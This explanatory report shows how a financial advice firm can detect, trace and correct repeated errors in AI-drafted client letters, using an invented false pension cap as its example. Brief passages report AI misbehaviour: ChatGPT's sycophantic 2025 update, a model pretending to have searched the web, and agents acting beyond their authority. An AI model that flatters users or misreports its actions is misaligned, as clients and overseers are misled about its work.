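Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on the repeated errors, because the researchers had selected them for being consistent. Its score can fall below 0.5, since right answers sometimes vary and then look more suspicious than the wrong ones. It is more informative that the other detectors, which don't depend on disagreement, also did worse on repeated errors. The second model helped because it often did not make the same mistake as the first. In one comparison, a large second model's activity worked almost as well alone as in combination, so a firm might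 be able to use this method without access to its main tool's internal activity.

Two other studies did not select errors for consistency. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 0.58. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model gave the same answer to a question every time, that answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on some kinds of question, although the share of consistent answers that are wrong will differ between models.

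*HACK* (2025) found more confident hallucinations when it halved the sampling temperature. A firm that keeps the temperature low to make its letters consistent should raise it for this test.

### Asking in different words

A firm's tool usually asks the model the same question in the same words for every client. An error that depends on those words will repeat in every letter, even if the model would answer correctly when asked differently. Rewording the question is therefore a better test than asking it again in the same words.

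In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used this idea to sort the errors of two small models on factual questions. They asked each question in up to 30 different wordings, with several sets of instructions and several temperature settings. Of the questions a model first got wrong, it answered 62% correctly in at least one other version. On 36%, it was confidently wrong in every version. On the remaining 2%, it never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once. About ten wordings were enough to sort most questions reliably.

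When the instructions invited the models to admit that they didn't know, the share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with some admission of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. Adding such an invitation to a firm's prompt takes almost no effort. It is unclear whether newer models would respond as strongly, and an adviser still has to act on the doubt when it appears.

Persistent errors were also the hardest to detect and correct. When the model was invited to admit doubt, seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed an average of 50% of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 36% of those that rewording could fix, though the methods varied widely. Of the errors they detected, they could correct only 2% of the persistent ones, compared with about 30% of those that rewording could fix. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of persistent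 errors, which suggests that such information often doesn't include the fact the model needs.

Rewording the question would help with the false pension cap only if it changed what the tool finds. A question that mentions money already taken from a pension might bring up the second fact sheet, but ten versions of "how much can she pay in?" would probably all bring up the first.

### Checks against source documents

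Software can compare each statement in a letter with the documents behind it, which catches figures that the model made up, but the checker has to look those figures up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts for planted errors and could look up single lines in the companies' financial statements.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
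| One | 32% |
| Three | 48% |
| Nine | 100% |

Each level had 25 faulty drafts, so the middle figures are rough. Still, a model that only read the draft caught none of the faulty drafts, while one that looked up enough lines caught all of them.

In the study, the model was also told to count three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each error that escaped. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so a full check saves more time than it takes if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. Only 3% of the invented firm's plans contain the false cap, so by this calculation the firm should not fully check every plan. But the calculation treats each draft as separate, so it leaves out the benefit that finding one false cap could prevent six more every week.

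This kind of check doesn't test whether the document is right or whether it applies to the client. All six of the invented firm's faulty letters would pass, because they quote an accurate fact sheet correctly.

An outdated document does more damage. If the store still holds last year's tax rates, the check will pass letters with the old rate and flag any letter in which the model gave the new one. An employee who trusts the check might then replace the correct rate with the old one.

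Documents written by experts can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues examined 98 medical notes by clinicians from two public collections, which researchers commonly use as answer keys for AI-written notes. Every note differed in at least one important way from the transcript of its consultation, averaging 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Many were facts the note had left out. An AI note that included those facts could lose marks for disagreeing with the answer key. Similarly, an advice firm that checks new letters against last year's could mark a correct letter as wrong because the old one contains a mistake.

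Source checks are especially likely to miss omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, observes that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in a draft points to an important case that it left out. The lawyer can only find that case by redoing the research. Leaving out an exception to a pension rule is the same kind of error.

### Model judges

A model judge can read more letters than any human reviewer, and good ones find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in papers about AI. When people examined 316 mistakes the checker had reported in other papers, they confirmed 83% of them.

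The share of errors caught depends heavily on which AI model does the checking. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two open models built for reviewing papers caught less than 3% of planted errors, while GPT-5.5 with structured instructions caught 73% to 84% of one broad type. Most systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones.

These percentages are averages over many different errors, but a repeated error is the same error appearing many times. Suppose a judge catches 71% of errors and the firm sends out six letters with the false cap. If the judge had an independent 71% chance of catching the error in each letter, the probability of missing all six would be 0.29^6, or about 0.06%. But the sentence containing the error is almost the same in all six letters. If the judge gives the same verdict every time, the probability of missing all six is 29%, and checking six more letters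 next week will not lower it.

In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge is especially likely to miss a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues (2025) examined the same problem with a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for the models' accuracy and uses the probability they give each possible answer. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's team also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and studied how judges favour models that resemble them.

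Suppliers often justify using an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that one judge came close to doctors' assessments of answers to patients' questions about surgery, but the paper warns that one AI system checking another may introduce correlated errors. High agreement can also be misleading, because when most answers are acceptable, two reviewers can agree often without finding the same faults. In a test of 60 cases in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a judge agreed with one human evaluator 80% of the time and with another 73%. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.44 for the first evaluator and 0.15 for the second.

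### Judges and missing information

All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's test were omissions. Fox and colleagues studied this weakness with AI-written summaries of medical consultations in mind. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Eight judge designs did so for 79% to 94% of the notes with added or altered information, but for only 50% to 63% of those with missing information, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

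Rewording the judge's instructions or taking a vote among several judgements did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues suggest that a question like "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look at. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version of this method caught 25% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A second caught 37%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

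Human reviewers do not seem to share this weakness. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most errors of both kinds.

An advice firm can shorten the list because it knows which facts change the advice. For example, it can give the judge two specific questions to answer in order: "Has this client drawn flexible income from a pension?" and "Which cap does the letter use?" The judge also needs the right cap from an official source. If it relies on its own memory of the rule, it may have learned the same mistake as the drafting tool and fail to catch it.

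### What each check catches

Reviewing answers one at a time still prevents a lot of harm. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the system identified most of the hallucinations, and the cardiologists and the system together made fewer errors overall. These doctors knew the subject and had the patient's information in front of them, and some of the errors were easy to recognise, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report never mentioned.

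| Check | Errors it catches | Repeated errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person reading one file | Wrong names, odd amounts, anything that conflicts with what the reader knows | A plausible rule that the reader doesn't know or has no time to look up |
| A client comparing sources | Old prices and interest rates | An exception that both sources leave out |
| Asking again in the same words | Guesses that change from one answer to the next | A wrong answer that the model gives every time |
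| Asking in different words | Errors that depend on how the tool puts the question | Errors from knowledge that the model lacks |
| Comparison with source documents | Invented figures and misquotations | Correct quotations from a document that is wrong, old or about other clients |
| A model judge | Many added or altered statements | Mistakes that the judge shares, and most omissions |
| A model judge with a list of facts to check | Some omissions of facts on the list | Exceptions that nobody put on the list |

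## Finding the pattern across clients

The false pension cap is hard to notice in one letter, but a firm that examines many files together can find it because it repeats. Some methods take hours of staff time each week and others take almost none, and each misses some kinds of error.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest practice is to pick files at random each week and have someone check them thoroughly. Suppose a share q of all files contains the error and the reviewer has a spotting rate s. Each file then has a probability qs of revealing the error, and the chance that m files reveal it is

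1 − (1 − qs)^m

At the invented firm, q is 3%. If reviewers check 20 of the 200 plans each week and spot the error in half of the checked plans that contain it, their chance of catching it in a given week is 1 − 0.985^20, or about 26%. The average wait is 1 divided by that chance, or about four weeks.

| Plans checked a week | Spotting rate | Chance of discovery each week | Average wait | Average number of clients affected by then | Loss at £1,200 each |
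|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 26% | 4 weeks | 23 | £27,600 |
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 14 weeks | 82 | £98,900 |
| 20 | 10% | 6% | 17 weeks | 103 | £123,500 |
| Any number | 0% | 0% | Never found | All 300 | £360,000 |

Reviewing 20 plans a week takes ten hours, at half an hour each. An unlucky firm will take much longer than average to find the error. A firm that reviews five plans a week has a 14% chance of still not having found it after half a year.

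The last row applies when the reviewer holds the same false belief as the tool, in which case no sample is large enough to reveal the error. An average spotting rate can hide this problem. Suppose half the firm's reviewers know about the lower cap and always spot the error, while the other half have never heard of it. The average is 50%, but if one person does all the sampling, the firm will either find the error in about two weeks or never find it. Sharing the files among several reviewers makes it likely that at least one of them knows about the cap.

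A firm can also find the error sooner with the same ten hours of checking by choosing files less randomly. It could sort clients into 20 groups by their circumstances and check one plan from each. One group might be people who have drawn on a pension and still pay in. Every plan in that group has the false cap, so the weekly chance of finding it would rise to 50% and the average wait would fall to two weeks. The gain disappears if no group matches the clients the error affects.

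The formula comes from auditing and quality control, and it holds for any kind of file. There is less evidence that reading output finds errors in a live AI system. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analysed 22 silent failures, which automatic checks did not report, in a personal assistant built on language models. A person reading the assistant's messages discovered roughly 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. In one case, the assistant turned an error message into a confident report about a crisis at a software company. Wu studied a single system and left out failures that the tests had caught, so the figure does not show that reading is better than testing in general.

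### Checking each claim once

Most of what a reviewer reads in a file was also in the last one. A firm can avoid this repeated work by checking claims instead of files. Software, usually a language model, extracts every rule, rate and limit stated in the week's plans and groups those that mean the same thing. An employee then looks up each distinct claim once in an official source and records the result, so only new claims need checking the following week.

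Suppose each plan contains 15 such claims. The firm's 5,200 plans over 26 weeks would contain 78,000, and looking up every one would take 6,500 hours at five minutes each. But if the first week's plans contain 150 distinct claims and each later week adds five new ones, the firm needs only 275 lookups, which take about 23 hours. One lookup is enough to catch a false claim whether it appears in one plan or in 156, while catching 100 different random slips would take 100 lookups.

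Grouping can hide an error like the false cap. "The cap is £60,000" is true for most clients. If the software groups the six false statements with the true ones, the employee will confirm the figure and approve them all. So the software must attach to each claim the facts that decide whether the rule applies. The claim then becomes "for a client who has drawn flexible income, the cap is £60,000", which is false and forms its own group. The letter may not mention the earlier withdrawal, so the software also needs the client's record.

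*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) measures whether extracted claims follow from the text, cover everything that can be checked, and keep the context they need. With the best method tested, 99% of extracted claims followed from the text, but that figure does not count claims the software missed. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) found that models extracting promises from company filings left some out, captured only part of others and merged separate ones. If the software merges a contribution limit and a tax rate into one claim, an employee might check only the rate and approve both.

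Extraction also fails if the software does not read the whole document. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) assessed a live business-analysis assistant that their team runs. To save money, they first used checks that read only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. In these checks, 18 of 20 reports seemed free of contradictions. Only one still seemed so when the checks read the full text.

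When a letter leaves out a warning, there is no false claim to extract. The firm can catch some of these omissions by listing the claims that each kind of client should receive and counting how many letters include them. For example, if 6 clients have drawn flexible income this week and none of their letters mentions the lower cap, the count will show the omission.

Academic publishing provides some evidence that checking claims in bulk finds errors that readers have missed. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist. But the checking can take a lot of work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers, and manual checks confirmed 30 as invented, or about one in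 15. Neither study tested whether grouping identical claims saves work, so that part of the case rests on arithmetic.

Software can also look for claims that contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built a tool for this in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), and eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it. People still had to check its results, and they confirmed only 23 of the 44 contradictions it flagged in a random sample of 700 facts. The invented firm's six faulty letters agree with one another, but comparing them with the whole document store might find the second fact sheet.

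### Test questions with known answers

A firm can test for errors before real clients expose them. It can write a set of invented client cases, work out the right answers from official sources, and run the cases through the whole workflow, including the document search, the prompt and the template. One case might be a 58-year-old who has drawn flexible income, for whom the right cap is £10,000. The firm runs the set every day, and again after any change to the model, the prompt, a document or the law.

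If a test case covers the error, the firm will usually find it within a day, perhaps before it affects any client. Otherwise, the tests will keep passing for as long as the error lasts.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that researchers never edit a test set once it is in use, because the results would no longer be comparable. Any revision should become a new, dated version. An advice firm needs a new version whenever a tax rule changes, or the tests will fail correct letters and pass outdated ones.

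Questions with one definite answer are the easiest to mark. In *Money Talks*, an FCA research note, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) had staff and software separately rate explanations of financial terms by two older GPT models. The two sets of ratings barely correlated. One likely reason is that the software compared each explanation with a reference text, so it would mark down a better explanation that used different words. An answer that is a single figure, such as £10,000, avoids most of this problem.

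Running the questions is cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimate that putting 100 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4.1 every hour would cost $332 a year. Each full advice letter would cost more than a multiple-choice answer because it is longer, but a daily run needs far fewer letters.

The firm also has to know when the model has changed, since suppliers don't always announce it. Chauvin and colleagues developed a check that sends the model a single letter, "x", and records the probabilities of the possible next words. It costs 14 cents a year. They ran it hourly on 189 model services for more than four months. At one provider, 14 services showed nine likely changes, a rate of about 2.2 a year for each service. Such a change is a good reason to rerun the full test set, though it doesn't mean that the pension answers are worse.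 Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace return these probabilities. For the others, *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical comparison that needs only samples of the model's text from different dates.

The most direct evidence on daily testing comes from Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*. They tested 35 customer-service agents every day for three weeks, with an average of 52 test conversations per agent. In seven of the 735 daily runs, an agent began to fail a test it used to pass, and the system repaired all seven faults within 24 hours. Both authors work for Yellow.ai, which runs the platform. Their 99% reliability figure is only the share of runs with no failed test, and they did not separately count faults that the tests missed. GPT-4.1 both played the agent and judged its answers. The failures were mostly skipped or misordered steps, which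 are easier to define in advance than a false tax rule.

Another way to assess a test set is to plant a fault and see whether the tests fail. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with 60 support tickets in each of two datasets. When the researchers removed key safety rules from the tool, the share of answers that followed policy fell by more than 90 percentage points and the tests blocked the release, though a fault that large is hard to miss. Planting faults is still worthwhile because it can expose broken checks. One of Wu's attempts revealed that 67 of the system's automatic checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. An advice firm could put the wrong cap in a copy of its prompt and confirm that the 58-year-old's case then fails.

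Tests are much better at preventing old errors from returning than at finding new ones. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the checks already in place would not have fully caught any of them. In 13 of the incidents, checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the problem's recurrences. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from April 2026, when Anthropic instructed its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

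### Replaying old files

Old client files can cover situations that nobody thought to put in a test set. Before a firm changes its tool, it can run last month's files through the new version and compare the results with the letters it sent.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about its use of tools. They then compared these forecasts with the rates after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replays were right about the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models handled them badly.

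The forecasts of exact rates were less dependable. In one behaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replays predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Replays also tend to miss failures too rare to show up in the sample.

The false cap would be common enough to appear in a sample of 200 old files, which would include about six affected clients. But if the old tool also gave the wrong cap, the old and new letters would match, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

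### A second calculation

A firm can check the tool's figures against an independent calculation. A small program takes each client's data from the original documents and uses the official rules to calculate the contribution cap, the tax due and the projected pension. The firm then lists every plan in which the two results differ. In the first week of the false cap, the list would show six clients whose letters all state a cap £50,000 too high.

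Differences between the tool's figures and the correct ones can reveal a shared cause, but the pattern is sometimes easier to see in percentages than in pounds. Suppose the tool projects growth of 5% a year when charges should reduce it to 4%. Every 20-year projection is then about 21% too high, since (1.05/1.04)^20 ≈ 1.21, whether the pension is worth £10,000 or £500,000.

Someone has to write the program and update it every tax year, working from the official rule. If the firm asks the same language model to write it, the program may contain the same wrong cap. The program also should not take its data from the form the tool filled in, because a misread retirement age would then affect both results.

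The support for this practice comes from auditing and older software, not from trials on AI-written advice. At AXA Rosenberg, a comparison of two versions of the risk model revealed the missing conversion. An independent calculation is accurate but narrow. For example, it can't show whether a fund suits a nervous client. Ren and Ahn found a similar trade-off with fixed rules for identifying failed answers. Measured against a language model's judgements, the rules were right whenever they flagged a failure, but they found only a third of the failures.

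### Watching for shifts in recommendations

Some errors change what a tool recommends to many clients at once. Factories detect similar shifts with a control chart, which plots one number over time and marks its normal range.

Suppose 30% of the invented firm's plans, or 60 of 200, normally recommend paying more into a pension. If the plans are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5 plans. The limits on a chart are usually three standard deviations from the average, so the firm would investigate any week with fewer than 41 such plans or more than 79.

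Now suppose a change to the prompt raises the average to 72. Each week still has only about a 14% chance of exceeding 79, so the chart would take about seven weeks on average to reveal the change. A sequential test can be quicker because it adds up evidence from week to week. A common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, uses a reference value halfway between the normal average and the shift that the firm wants to detect, which here is 66:

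new total = old total + this week's count − 66, or zero if the result is negative

The firm investigates when the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 18, false alarms would usually be years apart.

| Week after the change | Plans recommending higher contributions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 5 |
| 2 | 75 | 14 |
| 3 | 69 | 17 |
| 4 | 74 | 25 |

No week in this example goes above 79, but the running total passes 18 in the fourth week.

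Neither method would find the false pension cap. If one in five of the affected clients pays in more because of it, about one plan a week changes, much less than the normal variation. Charts are more useful for large effects in narrow groups. For example, if suggested stocks jumped as much as they did in Nandi's experiment, a chart for the most cautious clients alone would probably show it in the first week.

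An error present from the start also causes no shift. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests storing a model's early answers and comparing new answers both with them and with those from the most recent period. The comparison with the early answers can reveal a change too slow to notice from week to week, but it cannot show that the early answers were right.

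Keeping a chart takes little effort once the software exists, but investigating its alarms takes time. Recommendations also change for good reasons, such as the end of the tax year or a fall in the market.

A badly designed test can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Ren and Ahn showed this using 8,537 exchanges between their assistant and 1,136 users. They randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times, so any difference between the halves was due to chance. A standard test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could change the results. When they grouped exchanges by user and adjusted the thresholds, the rate fell to 4.5%. An advice firm has the same problem because one adviser's clients often resemble each other, so it should group its plans by adviser.

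Ren and Ahn then planted defects in the records of one half. The corrected test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed answers, 1.5 points in the use of a template where it did not belong, or 18.1 points in users repeating a request. They conclude that with this much traffic they can catch only large declines. They had not yet used the test on a real release.

Otherwise, the case for using charts on language models comes mainly from quality control. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a position paper rather than a trial, argues that sequential alarms should become a central tool for monitoring deployed models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that commercial monitoring products already use standard statistical tests to look for shifts in a model's output.

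### Grouping corrections and complaints

At a spotting rate of 30%, the invented firm's advisers already correct about two of the six faulty letters each week. If the firm recorded these corrections in one place and grouped them by rule, it could investigate any rule that advisers had corrected twice. It would have a 58% chance of recording two corrections of the false cap within a week, and a 91% chance within two weeks. This is quicker than the random sample and adds little work, because advisers already find and correct the errors.

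Busy advisers may not fill in a form for every correction. Software can instead compare each draft with the letter the adviser sent and record what changed. Even if the firm captured only a third of the corrections, it would have a 71% chance of capturing at least two within four weeks.

To group corrections by cause, the firm needs to know which prompt, documents and model version produced each letter. According to the law firm Goodwin, FINRA, which regulates American brokers, recommends logging prompts and outputs and tracking model versions, so brokers may already keep such records.

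Grouping error reports across different kinds of document can also help. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that uses one model for discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Staff report missing information in each kind of document too rarely to suggest a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the model drops information whenever the input is too long. An advice firm could do the same with reports about its letters, meeting notes and annual reviews.

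Client complaints would be slow to reveal the false cap, but they work better for faults that people notice immediately. Ren and Ahn found that users repeated their request after 51.5% of failed answers and 12.6% of successful ones. Users were also more likely to return within a week after a failure, often to retry the same task, so a firm that took return visits as a sign of satisfaction would have been wrong.

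An episode at Anthropic shows that complaints are valuable but can be hard to interpret. In spring 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code worse for different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but it had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. It made the last correction on 20 April and credited users' reports with making the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reports that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and others felt that the company had dismissed their complaints.

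Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar delay in 2025. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different systems, and the company had no clear way to connect the reports to its recent changes. Recording the software version with each complaint would have made that connection easier to find.

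Grouping corrections can reveal an error only if someone recognises it. If none of the firm's advisers knows about the lower cap, there will be no corrections to group.

### Releasing a change to a few clients first

A firm that changes its tool can use the new version for a small share of clients and keep the old one for the rest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5% to 10% of use, watching error rates and feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old version if they get worse. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends combining this with fixed tests, because a change can do well on selected cases and badly on unusual real documents.

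A two-day trial would be too short for the invented firm. A tenth of its plans is 20 a week, or eight in two working days, and there is only a 22% chance (1 − 0.97^8) that the false cap would affect any of those eight clients. The firm could run the trial for longer or deliberately include clients with unusual circumstances.

A staged release mainly limits the harm while people use other checks to find the error. If someone reads all 20 trial plans each week with a spotting rate of 50%, finding the error still takes about four weeks on average, but only about two clients have received the false cap by then, instead of 23. Running two versions takes some extra work, and most clients wait longer to benefit from an improvement. A staged release also doesn't limit the harm from errors in the existing tool, or from a change in the law that makes a correct answer wrong for everyone on the same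 day.

The best-documented examples are failures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead. It completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

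In the 2025 episode, Anthropic's usual process, which included benchmarks, spot checks and releasing changes to small groups first, did not catch the faults. One fault initially affected only about 0.8% of requests to one model, but after an unrelated change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. A small trial can therefore miss a fault that is rare at first or that nobody is measuring. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised more gradual releases and longer observation periods, but no results yet show how well they work.

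### Which practice finds which error first

An advice firm could start by recording advisers' corrections and running a set of test questions, since both take little work. Checking claims takes more work to set up, but it can find a false rule that no adviser knows is false and no test covers. The times below are for the invented firm's false pension cap.

| Practice | Error it finds soonest | Time to find the false cap | Evidence from language models |
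|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of files | One that affects many clients and that a careful reader recognises | About 4 weeks, with 20 plans a week and a 50% spotting rate | Indirect, from Wu's single system |
| Checking each claim once | A false rule or rate stated in many letters | About a week, if extraction keeps the client's circumstances | Bulk checks of citations, but no test of grouping |
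| Fixed test questions | A known error that returns after a change | A day if a case covers it, otherwise never | 35 live agents, tested by their supplier |
| Replaying old files | A new error that a change introduces | Never, if the old version had the same error | OpenAI's forecasts for its own models |
| Independent calculation | A wrong figure or formula | The first week, if the program includes the lower cap | None; support comes from auditing and older software |
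| Control chart or sequential test | A sudden shift in many recommendations | Probably never | Planted defects in one live assistant's records |
| Grouped adviser corrections | A false statement that some advisers recognise | One to two weeks, with a 30% spotting rate | A hypothetical hospital example |
| Grouped client complaints | A fault that clients can see for themselves | Possibly a year or more | Two episodes at Anthropic |
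| Staged release | An obvious fault that a change causes in most plans | About 4 weeks, but with a tenth as many clients affected | Mostly documented failures |

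## Tracing, correcting and compensating

Suppose the invented firm finds the false pension cap after 26 weeks, when 156 clients have it in writing. The firm has to stop the tool from repeating the error, find those clients, correct the source and every copy, tell the clients, and compensate them for their losses.

### Stopping the tool

An employee can switch off the drafting tool within minutes, but that delays all 200 plans a week. Holding back only the plans for clients who have drawn flexible income and still pay into a pension would delay six a week. That is enough if the firm knows the cause, but on the first day it probably doesn't, and a search that missed one fact sheet may be missing others. One compromise is to hold back every plan that recommends paying more into a pension, about 60 a week, until someone has traced the error.

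Someone should save copies of the prompt, the document store and the search settings before correcting anything, because a correction may erase the evidence of when the fault began.

### The look-back review

After finding an error, a firm searches its past files for every client the error affected. The cost of this search, called a look-back review, depends on which records the firm has kept.

| Record | What the firm can work out from it |
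|---|---|
| Date and model version | When the error began, and whether a supplier's update caused it |
| Full prompt | Whether the firm's own instructions caused it |
| Documents the search returned | Which letters relied on the ordinary fact sheet alone |
| Client's data at the time | Which clients the lower cap applied to |
| Draft, and letter as sent | What each client read, and whether an adviser had already corrected it |
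| Reviewer | Who approved the letters and may need training |

With all of these, an employee can list every letter where the client had drawn flexible income and the search returned the ordinary fact sheet but not the one about drawing a pension. The earliest letter on the list dates from 26 weeks ago, the day after someone changed the search settings. The list has 156 names, and reading those files at half an hour each takes 78 hours. The firm should also check the pension providers' statements, because a client whose form is wrongly marked "no" for flexible income will not be on the list.

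Now suppose the firm has kept only the letters. Reading all 5,200 from those 26 weeks would take 2,600 hours, or well over a year for one full-time employee, and the firm wouldn't know whether 26 weeks was far enough back. A text search for "£60,000" is faster, but it brings up many correct letters and misses some of the false ones. If it finds 120 of the 156 clients, 36 remain among about 5,080 other letters. If the firm then reads 300 of those as a check, there is a 12% chance that none contains the false cap. The firm would then probably close the review with 36 clients still misinformed.

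In this example, the most useful record is the firm's client data. Even with no record of what the tool did, the firm could use that data to list everyone who had drawn on a pension and was still paying in. That is 300 people over a full year, or 150 hours of reading. The tool's records matter more when the error doesn't depend on a client's circumstances. If a new model version sometimes dropped a warning from letters of every kind, the firm could narrow the search quickly only by version and date.

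### Correcting the source and its copies

The invented firm should correct the search, since both fact sheets are accurate. The false cap will also be in saved answers, in past plans that the tool uses as examples, and in the 156 filed letters, which next year's annual reviews would otherwise draw on. The firm needs those letters to work out compensation, so it shouldn't delete them, but it can move them to an archive that the tool cannot search and put a corrected note in each client's file.

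The firm then has to test the corrected tool repeatedly. A tool that still gave the wrong cap one time in 20 would have only about a 5% chance of passing 60 independent tests in a row (0.95^60).

### Telling clients and paying them

AXA Rosenberg took nearly ten months to tell its clients about its error. The invented firm can prevent some losses if it writes to clients quickly. If the 58-year-old pays in her £25,000 a year in equal monthly amounts from April, she passes her £10,000 cap with the fifth payment, in August. A letter in July telling her to stop paying in would spare her the whole £6,000 tax charge. The firm should therefore send a short warning as soon as it identifies an affected client, and calculate the loss afterwards.

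The firm has to work out each client's loss by comparing what the client did with what they would have done on the right advice, then add any penalty for late tax and whatever the money would have earned in the meantime. Paying everyone the average loss of £1,200 would be wrong for every client on the list. About 31 of the 156 overpaid and owe £6,000 each, so they would be £4,800 short. The other 125 or so stayed within the cap and lost nothing, but they still need the correction letter in case they plan to pay in more. Clients who have since left the firm need it too, since they may still be relying on the old letter.

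### FINRA's reports for 2026 and 2027

FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, included a section on generative AI for the first time in its 2026 annual report on firms' compliance work. That section, *GenAI*, suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs over time. This may include storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors or bias. The law firm Debevoise notes in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that this is much more specific than the previous year's report.

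Those suggestions cover much of what the invented firm needs. They do not mention retrieved documents, but the firm would have a record of the passages that the search added if it logged the full prompt rather than only what the employee typed.

FINRA states that the report creates no new legal or regulatory requirements, so its suggestions are not binding. Existing rules still apply, whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110, for example, requires a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits the firm's business, and FINRA says that using generative AI can also bring in its rules on recordkeeping, communications and fair dealing. No rule specifically requires prompt logs, but a broker without them might struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable.

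FINRA warns that AI agents' long chains of reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and that an agent may act beyond the authority its user intended. A look-back review of an agent's work would need a record of each action as well as the final letter.

FINRA's oversight report for 2027 came out on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA now warns that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, narrow access to the firm's systems, and no access to trading, payments or account changes. It also suggests clear authority to shut an agent down, so the invented firm would know in advance who may stop its tool.

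### The FCA's reliance on existing duties

The FCA has no separate rulebook for AI and relies mainly on two sets of binding rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. According to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*, FCA chair Ashley Alder called this approach critical to keeping pace with change.

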